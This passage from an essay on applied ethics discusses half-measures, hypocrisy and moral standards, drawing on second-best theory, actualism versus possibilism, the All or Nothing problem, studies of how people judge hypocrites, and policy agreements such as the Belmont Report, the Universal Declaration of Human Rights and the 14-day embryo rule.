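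Even then, the problem may not affect every value. Values are separable when the right trade-off between two of them does not depend on how much there is of the others. If prosperity is added to the model as a fourth value, and the society has 120 units but can still have only half as much security as freedom, its best division is 40 of freedom, 20 of security, and 30 each of equality and prosperity. Equality and prosperity keep their ideal balance because the rule restricts only freedom and security.

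Economists treat separability, where a failure in one area doesn't change what is best in the others, as a special case because it would be surprising in an economy with thousands of products. It is more plausible for moral reforms that have little to do with each other. For example, vaccinating children does as much good under a government that tortures prisoners as under one that doesn't.

But policies can be connected in ways that governments are badly organized to notice. In Goodin's example, spending a little on public housing can save a lot on hospitals, but the housing ministry pays while the health ministry gets the saving. The two ministries can therefore choose badly together even if each does its own job well.

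Goodin also notes that the theorem doesn't apply to people who care about only one thing, or who rank their concerns so strictly that no gain in a lower one can make up for a loss in a higher one. The minister may rank protecting children above cheap driving and refiners' profits in this way. If so, taxing the petrol monopoly is an improvement, because it cuts the damage from 2,000 to 750. The tax is worse than nothing only for someone who adds up everybody's gains and losses, as a utilitarian would.

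Economists disagree about what a government should do when it can reach neither the best outcome nor the second best. Yew-Kwang Ng argued that, under quite general conditions, it should still meet the conditions for the best outcome one at a time. Lipsey (2012) disputes this in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, arguing that the effect of any one policy change varies with its context. In the petrol example, breaking up the monopoly gains 400 if each unit does 10 of damage but loses 1,200 if each does 50. A government that can find out how much damage each unit does should do so before it adopts a general rule.

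The theorem is also no argument against having an ideal. Wiens (2016) concludes in *Assessing Ideal Theories* that reformers may still aim at one, but that whoever specifies it must study how institutions affect each other, a task ideal theorists usually leave to others.

### Professor Procrastinate

A single person can face a similar problem when the condition that fails is their own future conduct. Estlund illustrates this with Professor Procrastinate, an example that Holly Smith devised and Jackson and Pargetter (1986) later took up in *Oughts, options, and actualism*. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks the professor to comment on a paper that she is about to present to employers. He is able to write the comments, but he will not write them if he agrees to. If he agrees and writes the comments,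 she will get a first-rate job. If he declines, she will get mediocre comments from somebody else and a second-rate job. If he agrees and writes nothing, she will get no job at all.

Possibilists hold that he ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action he could take. Actualists hold that he ought to decline, because declining would in fact lead to a better outcome than agreeing.

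The usual objection to possibilism is that people who follow it can cause disasters. Suppose the student would kill herself if she got no job. A possibilist still has to say that the professor ought to agree, even if he is certain not to write the comments. Possibilists reply that he has an unconditional duty to agree and write the comments, and a conditional duty to decline if he is not going to write them.

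They have a similar answer to the objection that any sensible friend would tell him to decline. They agree that the friend should say so, but reply that good advice need not be true. Fred Feldman imagines a child who always does the opposite of what adults tell him. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right.

Critics say actualists let people off too easily, since the professor escapes a duty to help merely by being unreliable. In a harsher example, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he could kill nobody on either day. A simple actualist has to say that the murderer ought to kill one person today.

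Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, but they accept part of what possibilists say. They think the professor ought to agree and write the comments if the question is what he should do over the whole period, but ought to decline if the question is only whether to agree. They therefore deny that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. They agree that an ethical theory must always leave people able to do everything they ought to do, and on their theory the professor can. If he did agree and write the comments, agreeing would not let the student down, so he would have no duty to decline.

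Timmerman and Yishai Cohen propose a hybrid view with a practical "ought" that takes people's failings into account. In this sense, a person may have to do something wrong now to stop herself from doing something worse later. Securitists base the professor's obligation on what he can settle today. If firmly resolving now to write the comments would lead him to write them, he ought to make that resolution and agree. If no resolution would last, he should treat his future idleness as he would someone else's.

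Many policy cases are easier than the professor's because the obstacle is other people's conduct. If treasury officials will never pay for inspectors, a possibilist can let the minister take their refusal into account, just as an actualist can. But a cabinet that rejects a ban because it does not intend to enforce it is in the professor's position, since it is citing its own future neglect. It may be right not to pass a law that it won't enforce, but it has given no reason for failing to enforce it.

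### Saving one child of two

In the cases so far, the half-measure has worse results than doing nothing. "The All or Nothing Problem" (Joe Horton, 2017) is about a half-measure that has better results than doing nothing but still seems wrong. Two children are about to die. A passer-by can save one or both, but either way she will lose both arms.

Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, sets out the problem. It seems permissible for the passer-by to do nothing, because helping would require such a great sacrifice. It also seems wrong for her to save only one child, because saving both would require no greater sacrifice. Horton links these judgements with the principle that if one act is permissible and another is wrong, people ought to do the permissible act rather than the wrong one. It follows that she ought to save neither child rather than save one. That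 is hard to believe, since a decent morality would surely not discourage her from saving a child.

Horton's solution is to deny that she may always do nothing. If she is unwilling to give up her arms, she may keep them. But if she is willing to give them up for one child, she cannot cite their loss as a reason for not saving both, so she ought to save both. If she is not going to do that, she ought to do the next best thing and save one.

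Pummer raises two difficulties for this solution. First, giving up one's arms for strangers looks like a clear example of a supererogatory act, one that is good but goes beyond duty. On Horton's view, though, nobody who makes such a sacrifice to help others goes beyond duty, because anyone who makes it was willing to and so was obliged to. Second, his view seems to ask less of selfish people. If two people face the same choice and both keep their arms, but one was willing throughout to lose them and the other never was, his view implies that only the willing one has done wrong.

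Pummer rejects the linking principle instead. It works well in some cases, such as when someone may say something nice or say nothing, but should not say something nasty. Anyone who is not going to be nice should then keep quiet. But Pummer thinks the principle fails in a case he calls Hot Death. A man can press one button that saves a hundred children, or another that saves the same hundred and also saves a different child from losing a foot. Pressing either button will make him fall into red-hot coals and die in agony, so he may refuse to press both. It would be wrong to press the first button, because that needlessly lets a child lose a foot. By the linking principle, if he is not going to save the foot, he ought to let the hundred children die.

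Pummer concludes that the passer-by ought to save both children or neither, but that if she is not going to save both, she may save one. If there were three children and the sacrifice were the same, she ought to save all three or none. If she were not going to save three, she ought to save two or none, and if she were not going to save two, she may save one.

Horton and Pummer disagree about whether the rescuer has a duty to save one child once she has ruled out saving both. Pummer's answer fits better with the reason for letting her refuse, because losing both arms is as terrible for her after she has ruled out saving both children as it was before. Neither thinks she should let both children die if she will not save both, though the perfectionist's reasoning would require it.

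This does not help the pragmatist much either, because "better than nothing" is a poor defence of a half-measure if the full measure was just as easy to achieve. If the minister has the votes to ban leaded fuel for both cars and light aircraft, but exempts aircraft to please a friend who flies one, she acts wrongly, even though repealing the ban on cars would only make things worse. This does not settle how much blame she deserves.

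### The corrected premise

The pragmatist has to give up the general claim that imperfect application leads to better results than rejection. She can instead claim that a particular half-measure, given everything that will remain undone, will lead to better results than the alternatives, including doing nothing. Her conclusion still follows, but she has to defend this premise separately for each policy. She can't cite the merits of the whole policy as evidence, because a half-measure must be judged by its own results.

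The perfectionist has to make the same comparison. A partial measure sometimes does better than a fuller one, and Lipsey and Lancaster did not prove that partial measures do harm. A tax of 25 on the petrol monopoly charges the refiner for only half the damage but raises welfare from 400 to almost 447, whereas the full tax of 50 lowers it to 337.5.

"Results" has to cover more than welfare. Pummer describes a variant in which the passer-by gives up both arms to save one child's left arm, when for the same sacrifice she could have saved that arm and another child's life. He suggests that saving only the arm might be so disrespectful to the child who dies that it is worse than doing nothing. If so, judging a half-measure also requires asking whom it wrongs.

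Policymakers also have to consider how long the results will last. Goodin imagines a country with too little vaccine for everyone. Its best plan might be to vaccinate the people who travel between communities, since that could protect every community at once. But if new roads suddenly brought many more travellers, the plan could fail, and the country could not take back the doses it had already given. It might do better to vaccinate enough people in a few communities to stop the disease from spreading there, even though that leaves the others unprotected.

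## Falling short of a principle and giving it up

The minister who wants to ban leaded petrol still uses it in her own car. Her critics say that she should give up either the car or the principle, and she is keeping the car. Their argument from inconsistency goes as follows.

1. Nobody should hold a principle and keep breaking it.
2. The minister holds that nobody may poison children to make driving cheaper, and she keeps breaking this principle.
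3. She is not going to stop.
4. So she should give up the principle.

The first premise only rules out holding the principle while driving her current car, so she could also satisfy it by changing her car. Suppose the critics are right that she never will. Giving up the principle would make her consistent, but it would not reduce the lead in the air. It would also leave her with a false belief about what she may do to children, and with less reason to vote for the ban.

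Her defenders can argue for the opposite conclusion.

1. The principle is sound.
2. If two people break it equally often and only one of them accepts it, they do the same harm.
3. The one who accepts it is right about what she ought to do, and is more likely to do better later.
4. The other is more consistent, but consistency is worth little when it rests on a mistake.
5. So it is better to hold the principle and break it than to reject it.

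The argument works only for sound principles. An inquisitor who believes he must burn heretics but keeps letting them escape does better than one who burns them, and would do better still to give up the belief. The third premise is partly psychological, and it is false of anyone who treats having the right opinion as a substitute for acting on it.

People who accept a principle often act against it less than those who reject it, which makes the charge of inconsistency even more misleading. Suppose a man thinks it wrong to drive after drinking but does so twice a year, while his neighbour sees nothing wrong with it and drives home drunk every Saturday. Only the first man is inconsistent, although he drives after drinking far less often.

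In *Imperfection is OK*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2024) argues that norms against hypocrisy encourage this mistake. They make people feel that it is better to have low standards than to struggle to meet high ones, even if those with high standards behave better. He tells his applied ethics students that he still eats meat sometimes, although he doesn't really think it is justifiable, hoping they will feel less need to defend what they do themselves. Chappell's leniency about conduct does not extend to belief. He thinks it is fine, though not great, to spend money on oneself that could have gone to an effective charity, but that doing so is no excuse for opposing such charities.

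He adds that it is often easier to argue that everyone should do something than to do it alone. Some people seem hypocritical only because their principle has been misstated. A voter who supports higher taxes but sends the treasury no extra money is consistent if she thinks everyone should pay more together. The minister has no such defence, because her principle forbids what she does whether or not other drivers do it.

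Someone who often fails to act on a principle may still sincerely hold it, just as a smoker who fails to quit may sincerely want to quit. She may know that other people's suffering matters, and how much, but also value other things, such as time with her children. She then still has to decide how much to do for others, and setting a limit is a compromise between her values rather than a failure to follow one of them.

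A limit may even serve the principle. An altruist who gives away everything may burn out, and her misery may discourage others from altruism. These risks justify a limit only if the limit leads to more good in the end, and she has no reason to expect the most useful limit to be comfortable.

### Moral standards as prices

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander found that he gave less to charity when he saw no limit to how much he should give. In *The Economic Perspective On Moral Standards* (2018), he recalls thinking that he was a bad person for giving so little, but that if he gave more he would still be a bad person for not giving even more. So he kept giving the same small amount. Then he met a group of people who had agreed to give 10% of their income and to feel proud of it, and he immediately pledged to do the same.

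Alexander compares society to a company that sells moral respectability in exchange for effort. If it requires too little effort, people do less than they would have been willing to do, and if it requires too much, nobody buys. He compares setting an impossible standard to a chief executive telling her best salesman to sell a billion vacuum cleaners a year, which has the same effect as setting no target.

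He gives no figures, but a simple model shows how the idea could work. Suppose that the most people are willing to give ranges evenly from 0 to 20% of income, and that society calls people good if they give at least *t*%. Those who can reach the standard give exactly *t*, and those who cannot give nothing. The share who reach it is 1 − *t*/20, so average giving, as a percentage of income, is

*t*(1 − *t*/20).

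| Standard | Share of people who reach it | Average giving |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 75% | 3.75% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% |
| 15% | 25% | 3.75% |
| 20% | 0% | 0% |

The best standard is 10%, which results in average giving of 5%. It matches the pledge only by coincidence, because of the range chosen. If people instead got credit for giving as much as they individually could, average giving would double to 10%. Even with only three levels of credit, at 5%, 10% and 15%, the average would be 7.5%.

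Alexander recommends that people adopt the strictest moral rule they will actually keep, and he compares this to price discrimination, in which a seller charges each customer as much as that customer will pay. Most vegetables make him gag, and he kept failing to be a vegetarian. He then adopted a laxer rule, under which he eats no animals except fish at home but may eat any meat except chicken in restaurants, and he now eats much less meat. However, people who choose their own rule have a motive to exaggerate how hard a stricter one would be to keep.

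The most doubtful assumption in the model is that people who cannot reach the standard give nothing. Suppose they give a fraction *c* of the most they are willing to give. Average giving is then

*t*(1 − *t*/20) + *ct*²/40,

and the best standard is 20/(2 − *c*). If *c* is a half, the best standard is about 13%. If *c* is 1, so that people who fall short still do all they can, the best standard is 20% and it raises the full 10%. A high standard therefore costs something only to the extent that people who miss it stop trying. Perfectionists who tell them that falling short is no better than rejecting the standard are lowering *c*, and so lowering the standard that society can afford to set.

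Every contribution also counts equally in the model. A friend of Alexander's objected that solving some problems depends on extraordinary effort from a few people. A thousand amateurs who each spend an hour on cancer research will achieve almost nothing, so for such problems the best standard could be one that most people ignore and a few accept.

Alexander also considers an easier rule, to be morally better than average. If everyone tried to follow it, the average would keep rising, and he suspects that something like this has happened with racism and sexism. Schwitzgebel (2018) argues in *Aiming for Moral Mediocrity* that most people aim to be about as good as their peers. If everyone only matched the average, it would stay where it is.

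None of this determines what people owe others. Alexander says he is treating the standard for a "good person" as a matter of social engineering. Someone could therefore accept his whole argument, praise a neighbour for giving 10%, and still believe the neighbour ought to give half.

### Principles that seem to require too much

Someone who keeps falling short of a principle may decide that it is too demanding to be true. Philosophers call this the demandingness objection and usually direct it at consequentialism. Sobel illustrates it in *Understanding the Demandingness Objection* with Harriet Tubman, who escaped from slavery in Maryland and returned between 13 and 19 times to rescue between 70 and 300 people, even though she had seizures from a childhood head injury and there were rewards for her capture. She could probably have made one more trip. If every act is wrong unless it does as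 much good as possible, then even Tubman was too selfish to be morally acceptable, which is absurd.

Sobel nevertheless denies that the objection can refute consequentialism by itself. His earlier paper, *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection* (2007), describes a case in which Joe has two healthy kidneys and Sally will die unless she gets one of them. Consequentialism requires Joe to give her a kidney, which many people think is too much to ask. But a theory that allows him to refuse leaves Sally to die, and her death is a greater loss than his kidney. People who complain only about Joe's loss must already believe that the losses a theory requires people to bear matter more than the losses it allows them to suffer. Consequentialists deny this, so the objection assumes what it needs to prove.

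Ordinary morality can be just as demanding. Sally may not take Joe's kidney by force, even though she will die without it, and hardly anyone thinks this rule is too demanding. In the blog post *Is Consequentialism More Demanding?* (2016), Chappell endorses Sobel's argument and points out that supposedly moderate views of charity are extremely burdensome for the people who need help most.

Sobel's argument is compatible with other objections to consequentialism. If people have a special claim over their own bodies, for example, Joe may keep his kidney for that reason. But he cannot cite the size of his loss and ignore Sally's. The minister's position is worse than Joe's because she is harming children, not merely failing to help them, and according to almost every moral theory, people should make some sacrifices to avoid doing harm.

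This still leaves the problem of Tubman. Scalar consequentialists such as Alastair Norcross solve it by rejecting the line between permissible and impermissible acts and ranking acts only as better or worse. On their view, one more trip would have been better, but Tubman broke no requirement by not making it, because morality has no requirements. The argument from inconsistency then does not apply. Someone who thinks it best to give 20% of her income and gives 5% has done better than if she had given nothing, and there is no further question of whether she has failed.

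Love of All Wisdom's *In defence of moral laxity* (2024) quotes Chappell saying much the same about the 10% pledge. He cares that the pledge is very worthwhile and isn't much interested in whether it is a duty. The post agrees with him that philosophers have paid too much attention to the boundary of the permissible, but rejects his reasons.

The scalar view has an awkward implication for very bad acts, which is that a murderer who kills nine people instead of ten has simply done better. Its defenders can still favour laws against murder, and blame for murderers, because both do good, but somebody then has to decide where to draw the lines. The minister has to set a limit in grams per litre and decide what happens to garages that exceed it, because she cannot just write "less lead is better" into a statute.

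Other consequentialists, known as satisficers, still distinguish right acts from wrong ones but require people only to do enough good, perhaps 70% of what they could. Someone who has already done enough would then be free to prevent further good for no reason. Chappell (2019), in *Willpower Satisficing*, tries to avoid this problem by defining "enough" in terms of willpower. If saving a second person takes no extra willpower, having saved the first is no excuse for leaving the second. This fits the judgement in the All or Nothing Problem that it is wrong to save only one child when saving both would be no harder.

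Sobel also lists a reply from Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, who keep the high standard but separate it from blame. They argue that even if Tubman fell short of it, people should only praise her, because criticism would discourage others from trying.

### Blaming people who help a little

In practice, people sometimes put more blame on those who help a little than on those who do nothing. The blogger Jai described this pattern in *The Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics* (2015). The name comes from an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which observing a particle changes its state. In the ethical version, which Jai rejects, anyone who notices or gets involved with a problem becomes responsible for it, even if they make it slightly better.

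In 2012, for example, the marketing company BBH Labs paid 13 homeless volunteers in Austin, Texas, $20 a day, plus whatever people donated, to carry wireless hotspots around a festival. Journalists attacked the company but not the many others that had done nothing for homeless people in Austin. When Detroit began to cut off water to people who had not paid their bills, the animal rights group PETA offered to pay the bills of families who went vegan for 30 days, and it too drew more anger than people who had offered nothing. New York was already helping as many people as it could through its Homebase programme when it began to track a control group made up of some of the applicants it had turned away. The Manhattan borough president demanded that the city stop experimenting on vulnerable people.

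Jai chose these cases to make a point, so they do not show how common the pattern is. Some critics may also have objected to how the organisations helped rather than how little they helped. Someone can reasonably think it degrading to use a person as a wireless router, or wrong to use a family's need for water to change its diet. But people who object to one way of helping should expect at least as much of those who did not help at all.

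In a later essay, *More Drowning Children*, Alexander accepts that the idea describes some of people's intuitions but thinks it would be a terrible guide to action. He imagines a woman who lives beside a river that carries a drowning child past about once an hour, and who saves one child a day. She offers to pay 80% of the cost of a lifeguard if her neighbour, who is equally rich but lives out of earshot, will pay the rest. The neighbour refuses and calls her a monster for saving only one. Alexander thinks she is obviously the better person, even though she is the one who has got involved.

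He also describes a man who could spend $525 either on moving his cabin away from such a river or on curing a near-stranger's rare disease. If getting involved makes people guilty, moving the cabin is the moral choice, even though just as many children drown. A rule like that protects people's reputations. It would also give the minister a reason not to send inspectors to half the country, since the other half would complain of neglect, while perhaps nobody would complain if she sent none.

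### The preacher and the principle

Ted Haggard, an American evangelical preacher, often condemned homosexual sex from the pulpit while secretly having it with his masseur. Rossi uses him as a classic example of a hypocrite in *Hypocrisy is Vicious, Value-Expressing Inconsistency*. Many people would say that Haggard's conduct discredits what he preached, and there is some truth in this.

If his conduct shows that he never believed the principle, anyone who accepted it on his word has lost a reason to believe it. This matters less when other evidence is available. If a doctor smokes, her patients can still see from the death rates that tobacco is dangerous. His conduct may also show that the principle is hard to keep, but Estlund's point about lying applies here too, that a rule can be correct even if people are very unlikely to obey it.

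Critics of Haggard's principle have a better argument. They can say that it required him to go without love and sex but prevented no harm, and that his secret life shows how hard this was for him. That would be a serious objection, but it would be just as serious if he had obeyed the principle and been miserable, so his inconsistency doesn't strengthen it. A preacher who condemns theft and steals from the collection plate is no more consistent than Haggard, and nobody thinks theft is more acceptable as a result.

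Inconsistency does bear on the truth when someone gives opposite verdicts on similar cases. In another of Rossi's examples, a Philadelphia football fan wants severe punishment for people who destroyed property during riots in a Black neighbourhood, but when fans of his own team burn cars, he says they were only letting off steam. Unless the cases differ in a relevant way, at least one of his verdicts must be wrong, though the inconsistency doesn't show which. Similarly, if the minister bans leaded fuel for cars but exempts her friend's aircraft, her critics can fairly say she has made a mistake somewhere, but she could correct it by banning both.

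Hypocrites may lose their standing to blame, meaning their entitlement to hold other people to account. G. A. Cohen drew attention to this idea in a 2006 paper about who may condemn terrorists, where he argued that facts about critics can undermine their position to condemn in good faith. A judge who owns shares in a company should not hear a case against it, even though her verdict might be correct. Similarly, the minister is badly placed to scold other drivers, but her criticism is as true as it would be coming from somebody with an electric car. She also does not need standing to blame drivers in order to propose a ban on their fuel, because her authority to propose laws comes from her office.

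Philosophers disagree about why hypocrites lose this standing, and about whether "standing" is the right way to describe what is wrong with them. University at Buffalo's *New theory explains moral reaction to hypocrisy* (2025) reports a model by Schaefer and Jeffers that uses game theory to study how people send each other true and false signals about their morals. On their account, objecting to hypocritical blame helps keep moral communication reliable, and people misuse the charge when they make it only for attention or political advantage. By this test, a newspaper may tell voters about the minister's car, since she has let them think better of her than she deserves. It would misuse the story by offering the car as a reason to vote against the ban.

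### How people judge hypocrites

Psychologists have found evidence that people dislike hypocrites mainly because they send false signals. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) ran five studies in which people judged characters in short stories. The first had 619 participants, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, and dealt with misconduct such as cheating in a chemistry exam or taking drugs to run faster. Participants thought better of a character who condemned the misconduct, but only if they didn't know how the character behaved. In the second study, condemning bad behaviour improved a character's reputation more than the character saying outright that they didn't do it.

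The third study was about illegal music downloads. Participants thought worse of a downloader who had condemned downloading than of one who had lied about doing it. The fourth introduced "honest hypocrites", who condemn something but admit that they sometimes do it. Participants judged them no worse than people who did the same thing and said nothing about it. In the fifth study, confessing to an unrelated offence did not make participants judge hypocrites less harshly.

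This is good news for Chappell, who admits in class to eating meat, and for the minister, who could be equally open about her car. But a pragmatist often wants to say that breaking the principle is sometimes acceptable. Huppert, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *On Being Honest About Dishonesty*, tested how people react to this claim in six experiments with 3,545 participants in total.

In one study, participants read about a fictional candidate from their own party. Depending on the version, he told an interviewer that it is never okay for a politician to lie, said that it is sometimes okay, or did not discuss the subject. Participants rated how likely they were to vote for him, from 1 to 7, before and after learning that he had lied about who funded his campaign.

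| What the candidate said about lying | Before the lie came out | After |
|---|---|---|
| It is never okay | 4.80 | 3.05 |
| It is sometimes okay | 2.41 | 1.86 |
| Nothing | 4.72 | 3.24 |

The candidate who had said "never" lost the most support, and participants considered him the most hypocritical. He still ended with much more support than the candidate who had said "sometimes", who had lost so much by saying so at the start that he had little left to lose. Participants also expected the "sometimes" candidate to be less honest in future, and in the statistical analysis this expectation damaged his moral reputation far more than perceived hypocrisy damaged his rival's.

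Most participants punished others for a view they shared, that lying is sometimes okay. In a pilot study at a university, only 10% privately thought that lying is never okay, but 29% would say so in public if they wanted people to trust them. American officials whom Huppert and colleagues surveyed also expected voters to trust a liar who said lying is never okay more than one who said it sometimes is.

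The penalty is moderate and does not appear in every case. Across ten of the team's studies, people judged flexible speakers an average of 0.3 standard deviations less moral than absolute ones. In an experiment with small sums of money at stake, participants did not judge selfish liars who had said "sometimes" significantly less moral than those who had said "never", though they still trusted flexible speakers less overall. Speakers who said that lying is "rarely" okay mostly avoided the penalty. In the same experiment, 42% of participants relied on their word, compared with 47% for "never" and 31% for "sometimes".

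So pragmatists are penalised for being candid about exceptions, and politicians have an incentive to profess standards that they don't intend to keep. Huppert and colleagues tested only honesty, so it is uncertain how far this extends to other principles. They suggest that hypocrites may be judged more harshly over offences that people can easily avoid altogether, such as stealing bicycles, whereas everyone expects a few lies. Honesty is also unusual because a politician who says that lying is sometimes okay gives voters a reason to doubt everything else he says, including his promises. Saying the same of leaded fuel would give them a reason to doubt only his commitment to clean air.

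Saying that lying is "sometimes okay" lowers the standard, whereas saying that it is always wrong and then admitting to it concedes a failure to meet the standard. Jordan and colleagues studied admissions of failure, but none of the speakers in these six experiments made one. The minister can use the same distinction when she defends a partial ban. If she says that a little lead is acceptable, voters may conclude that she doesn't care much about lead. She would probably do better to say that no child should breathe it, that her bill wrongly leaves out light aircraft because she lacks the votes, and that her own car is part of the problem. She probably won't get much credit for admitting the last part, since people in Jordan's study judged honest hypocrites only as favorably as those who had said nothing.

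## Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on a theory

The minister could win some of the votes she lacks without converting anyone to her moral theory. A utilitarian, a follower of Kant, and a colleague who thinks that people hold the earth in trust from God can all accept her principle and vote for the bill, as long as nobody insists on a preamble explaining why it is right.

The minister may also be unsure which of these views is correct. Her colleagues' votes would not settle that, so she would need a way to choose a policy while unsure.

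### Agreeing on the result

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls votes like these incompletely theorized agreements. People agree on a result, and usually on a modest reason for it, but not on the general theory behind the reason. Some people want the law to protect endangered species because they believe they have duties to nature itself. Others want stable ecosystems, or hope that an obscure plant will cure a disease.

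Sunstein was writing mainly about judges, who have to decide many cases quickly and then go on working together. He thinks they should look for the least abstract reason that settles a case, and become more theoretical only if they have to. A judge who does this can rule against a colleague's view of a contract without attacking her religion or philosophy.

People can also agree on a principle and disagree about cases. Almost everyone thinks murder is wrong, but they disagree about whether abortion is murder. American legislators have created large regulatory agencies by agreeing that regulation should be "feasible" or leave "a margin of safety", and leaving others to work out what those terms mean. Rawls hoped for agreement at this abstract level among people with different religions and philosophies. Sunstein is more interested in people who cannot agree on abstractions but can agree on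 who should win a case.

He compares moral knowledge to knowing that dropped objects fall, which people can know without knowing why. Similarly, someone can know that slavery is wrong without knowing why it is wrong. Like Sen's mountain example, the comparison is less helpful in disputed cases.

Avoiding theory also has a drawback, as one of Sunstein's own examples shows. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, said that the commission that wrote America's sentencing guidelines had relied on past practice because it was impossible to work out a rational scale of punishments. He explained that people had good arguments "all over the place pointing in opposite directions". Relying on past practice let the commission finish its work, but it would have preserved much of what was unfair in earlier sentences.

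In *Incomplete Ideal Theory*, Berg (2019) proposes that political philosophers also use Sunstein's method. If philosophers stop claiming their ideals are complete, people with different ideals may be able to agree on the next improvement.

### The Belmont commission

In 1974 the US Congress set up a commission on the ethics of experiments on people. Five of its 11 members were scientists, and the rest were lawyers, theologians and other non-scientists. They had to say, among other things, when researchers could use young children or prisoners. One commentator expected to see "matters of eternal principle decided by a six to five vote".

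The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who worked with the commission for several years, reports in *Equity and Principles* (1982) that its members came close to agreement on almost everything, including quite detailed recommendations, and that they never divided into scientists and non-scientists. They took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it with clearer ones. But when they tried to explain which principles supported their conclusions, Toulmin writes, "they could not agree why they agreed about it". The Catholics appealed to Catholic principles and the humanists to humanist ones.

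Toulmin concluded that the principles had added nothing to the recommendations. The commissioners were more certain of their judgement on a given question, such as consent for experiments on five-year-olds, than of any principle they gave for it. He suspected that each commissioner used principles mainly to connect the shared conclusion to their other beliefs.

Toulmin was arguing against what he saw as an excessive faith in principles, so the story suited his argument. Congress had also ordered the commission to identify basic ethical principles, and in the Belmont Report of 1978 it chose respect for persons, beneficence and justice. The National Academies describe these as the principles on which the commission's recommendations rested. But the commission had published its recommendations on fetal research three years earlier, in 1975, which fits Toulmin's account better. Albert Jonsen,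 one of the commissioners, partly agrees with both accounts. In *The Birth of the Belmont Report*, he told a later commission that the members believed in principles but "worked as casuists", meaning that they reasoned from case to case.

The report didn't say what to do when its principles conflict. Jonsen thinks respect for persons took priority in practice, since the commission read beneficence and justice narrowly. It took beneficence to concern harm and benefit to the individual subject, and justice to concern choosing subjects fairly. It didn't decide how much a society may ask of individuals for research that could help everyone.

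This became a problem within a few years. The commissioners had not considered epidemics, which they thought "had all gone away", and then AIDS appeared. Research seemed necessary even if it meant limiting individual autonomy to some extent. At the same time, desperate patients claimed a right to take part in trials of unproven drugs, and the report, written to protect people from researchers, offered little guidance on their claim. The commission had recommended a permanent board to interpret its principles, but in Jonsen's account the board existed only on paper. He suspected that the local committees that review research applied the principles mechanically, and he had met many committee members who knew nothing about the report.

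The commissioners' agreement about cases therefore did not help much with cases they had not considered. Ranking the three principles might have helped, but the commissioners would have had to guess the right ranking before seeing the problem. Jonsen still thought in the end they had chosen the right principles.

### Human rights without a foundation

While the United Nations was preparing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, UNESCO, its cultural agency, asked thinkers from many countries what human rights were and what justified them. The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who introduced the published replies, told a story about a meeting where someone was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They replied that they agreed "on condition that no one asks us why".

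Maritain did not write the Declaration, though people often tell this anecdote as a story about how it was written. *Una introducción a la relación entre Jacques Maritain y algunos redactores nucleares* (Pallares Yabur, 2018) describes his role in the drafting as marginal. He was influential as an advocate, and the historian Samuel Moyn says in the Centre for Public Christianity's *On the champions of human rights* that probably no other intellectual of the time said as much in favour of human rights. The anecdote is therefore evidence of how some philosophers and their governments' advisers talked, and the delegates who negotiated the text may have had other reasons for agreeing.

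Maritain himself believed that human rights rest on natural law, a moral order that people can discover by reason, but he did not think everyone had to accept this before they could agree on a list of rights. John Stuart Mill had made a similar observation a century earlier, in a passage that Sunstein quotes, when he called mankind "more nearly of one nature, than of one opinion about their own nature".

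Some contributors to the survey hoped for more. In a reply reprinted in The UNESCO Courier, the Indian poet and politician Humayun Kabir wrote that the days of divergent conceptions of human rights "are gone for good". When the General Assembly voted in December 1948, no country opposed the Declaration, but the Soviet Union and its allies abstained, as did Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

Maritain expected the disagreement to come back. He later wrote that liberals and communists might draw up identical lists of rights but would apply them differently, because each group would let a different right limit the others. The Declaration lists both free speech and an adequate standard of living, and does not rank them. When governments tried to turn it into binding law, they wrote two treaties, one for civil and political rights and one for economic, social and cultural rights, and did not finish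 either until 1966. The United States has signed but not ratified the second, and China has signed but not ratified the first.

Philosophers still have not agreed on a foundation, so waiting for one would hardly have helped. Meanwhile, prisoners and dissidents have had a text to cite against governments that voted for it.

### Fourteen days

In 1982 the British government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules for fertility treatment and research on human embryos. Many witnesses wanted the committee to start with the question of when life begins, or whether an embryo is a person. Warnock (1985) explains in *Moral Thinking and Government Policy* why it refused. An embryo is obviously alive, but so are eggs and sperm, and being alive doesn't determine how anyone should treat them. She thought that asking whether an embryo is a person really meant asking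 whether law or morality should treat it as one, even though it sounds like a question of fact.

The committee considered a simple utilitarian argument, that embryos feel no pain and research on them could help a great many people. It found that the argument would justify too much, because if only pain mattered, a scientist could keep embryos alive for weeks under anaesthetic, which nobody would tolerate. Most members wanted to allow research because of its benefits, but only under licence and for no more than 14 days after fertilization. At about that time a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, after which an embryo can usually no longer split into twins. Warnock admits that the limit "was not utilitarian at all, but intuitive, and, perhaps, sentimental".

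This agreement was less complete than the one Toulmin had seen. Some members held that even an embryo of a few cells is a potential person, and that the law should protect it as it protects actual people. They supported the licensing body but would not accept the research. Warnock thought there was no compromise between allowing limited research and allowing none, so the majority recommended what it thought right. She hoped for a law to which everyone could consent "whatever their mental reservations".

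People could consent to the limit partly because almost nobody liked having no law. The public feared what might be going on in laboratories, and scientists feared private prosecutions. Parliament adopted the limit in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which forbids keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appears or after 14 days, whichever comes first. Many other countries copied the limit.

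The law did not settle what an embryo is worth. The committee had given the embryo a "special status" without saying what that status was, and Warnock later regretted the report's talk of respect. She said in 2002 that "you cannot respectfully pour something down the sink", according to the Progress Educational Trust's *The 14-day rule for human embryonic research in the UK*.

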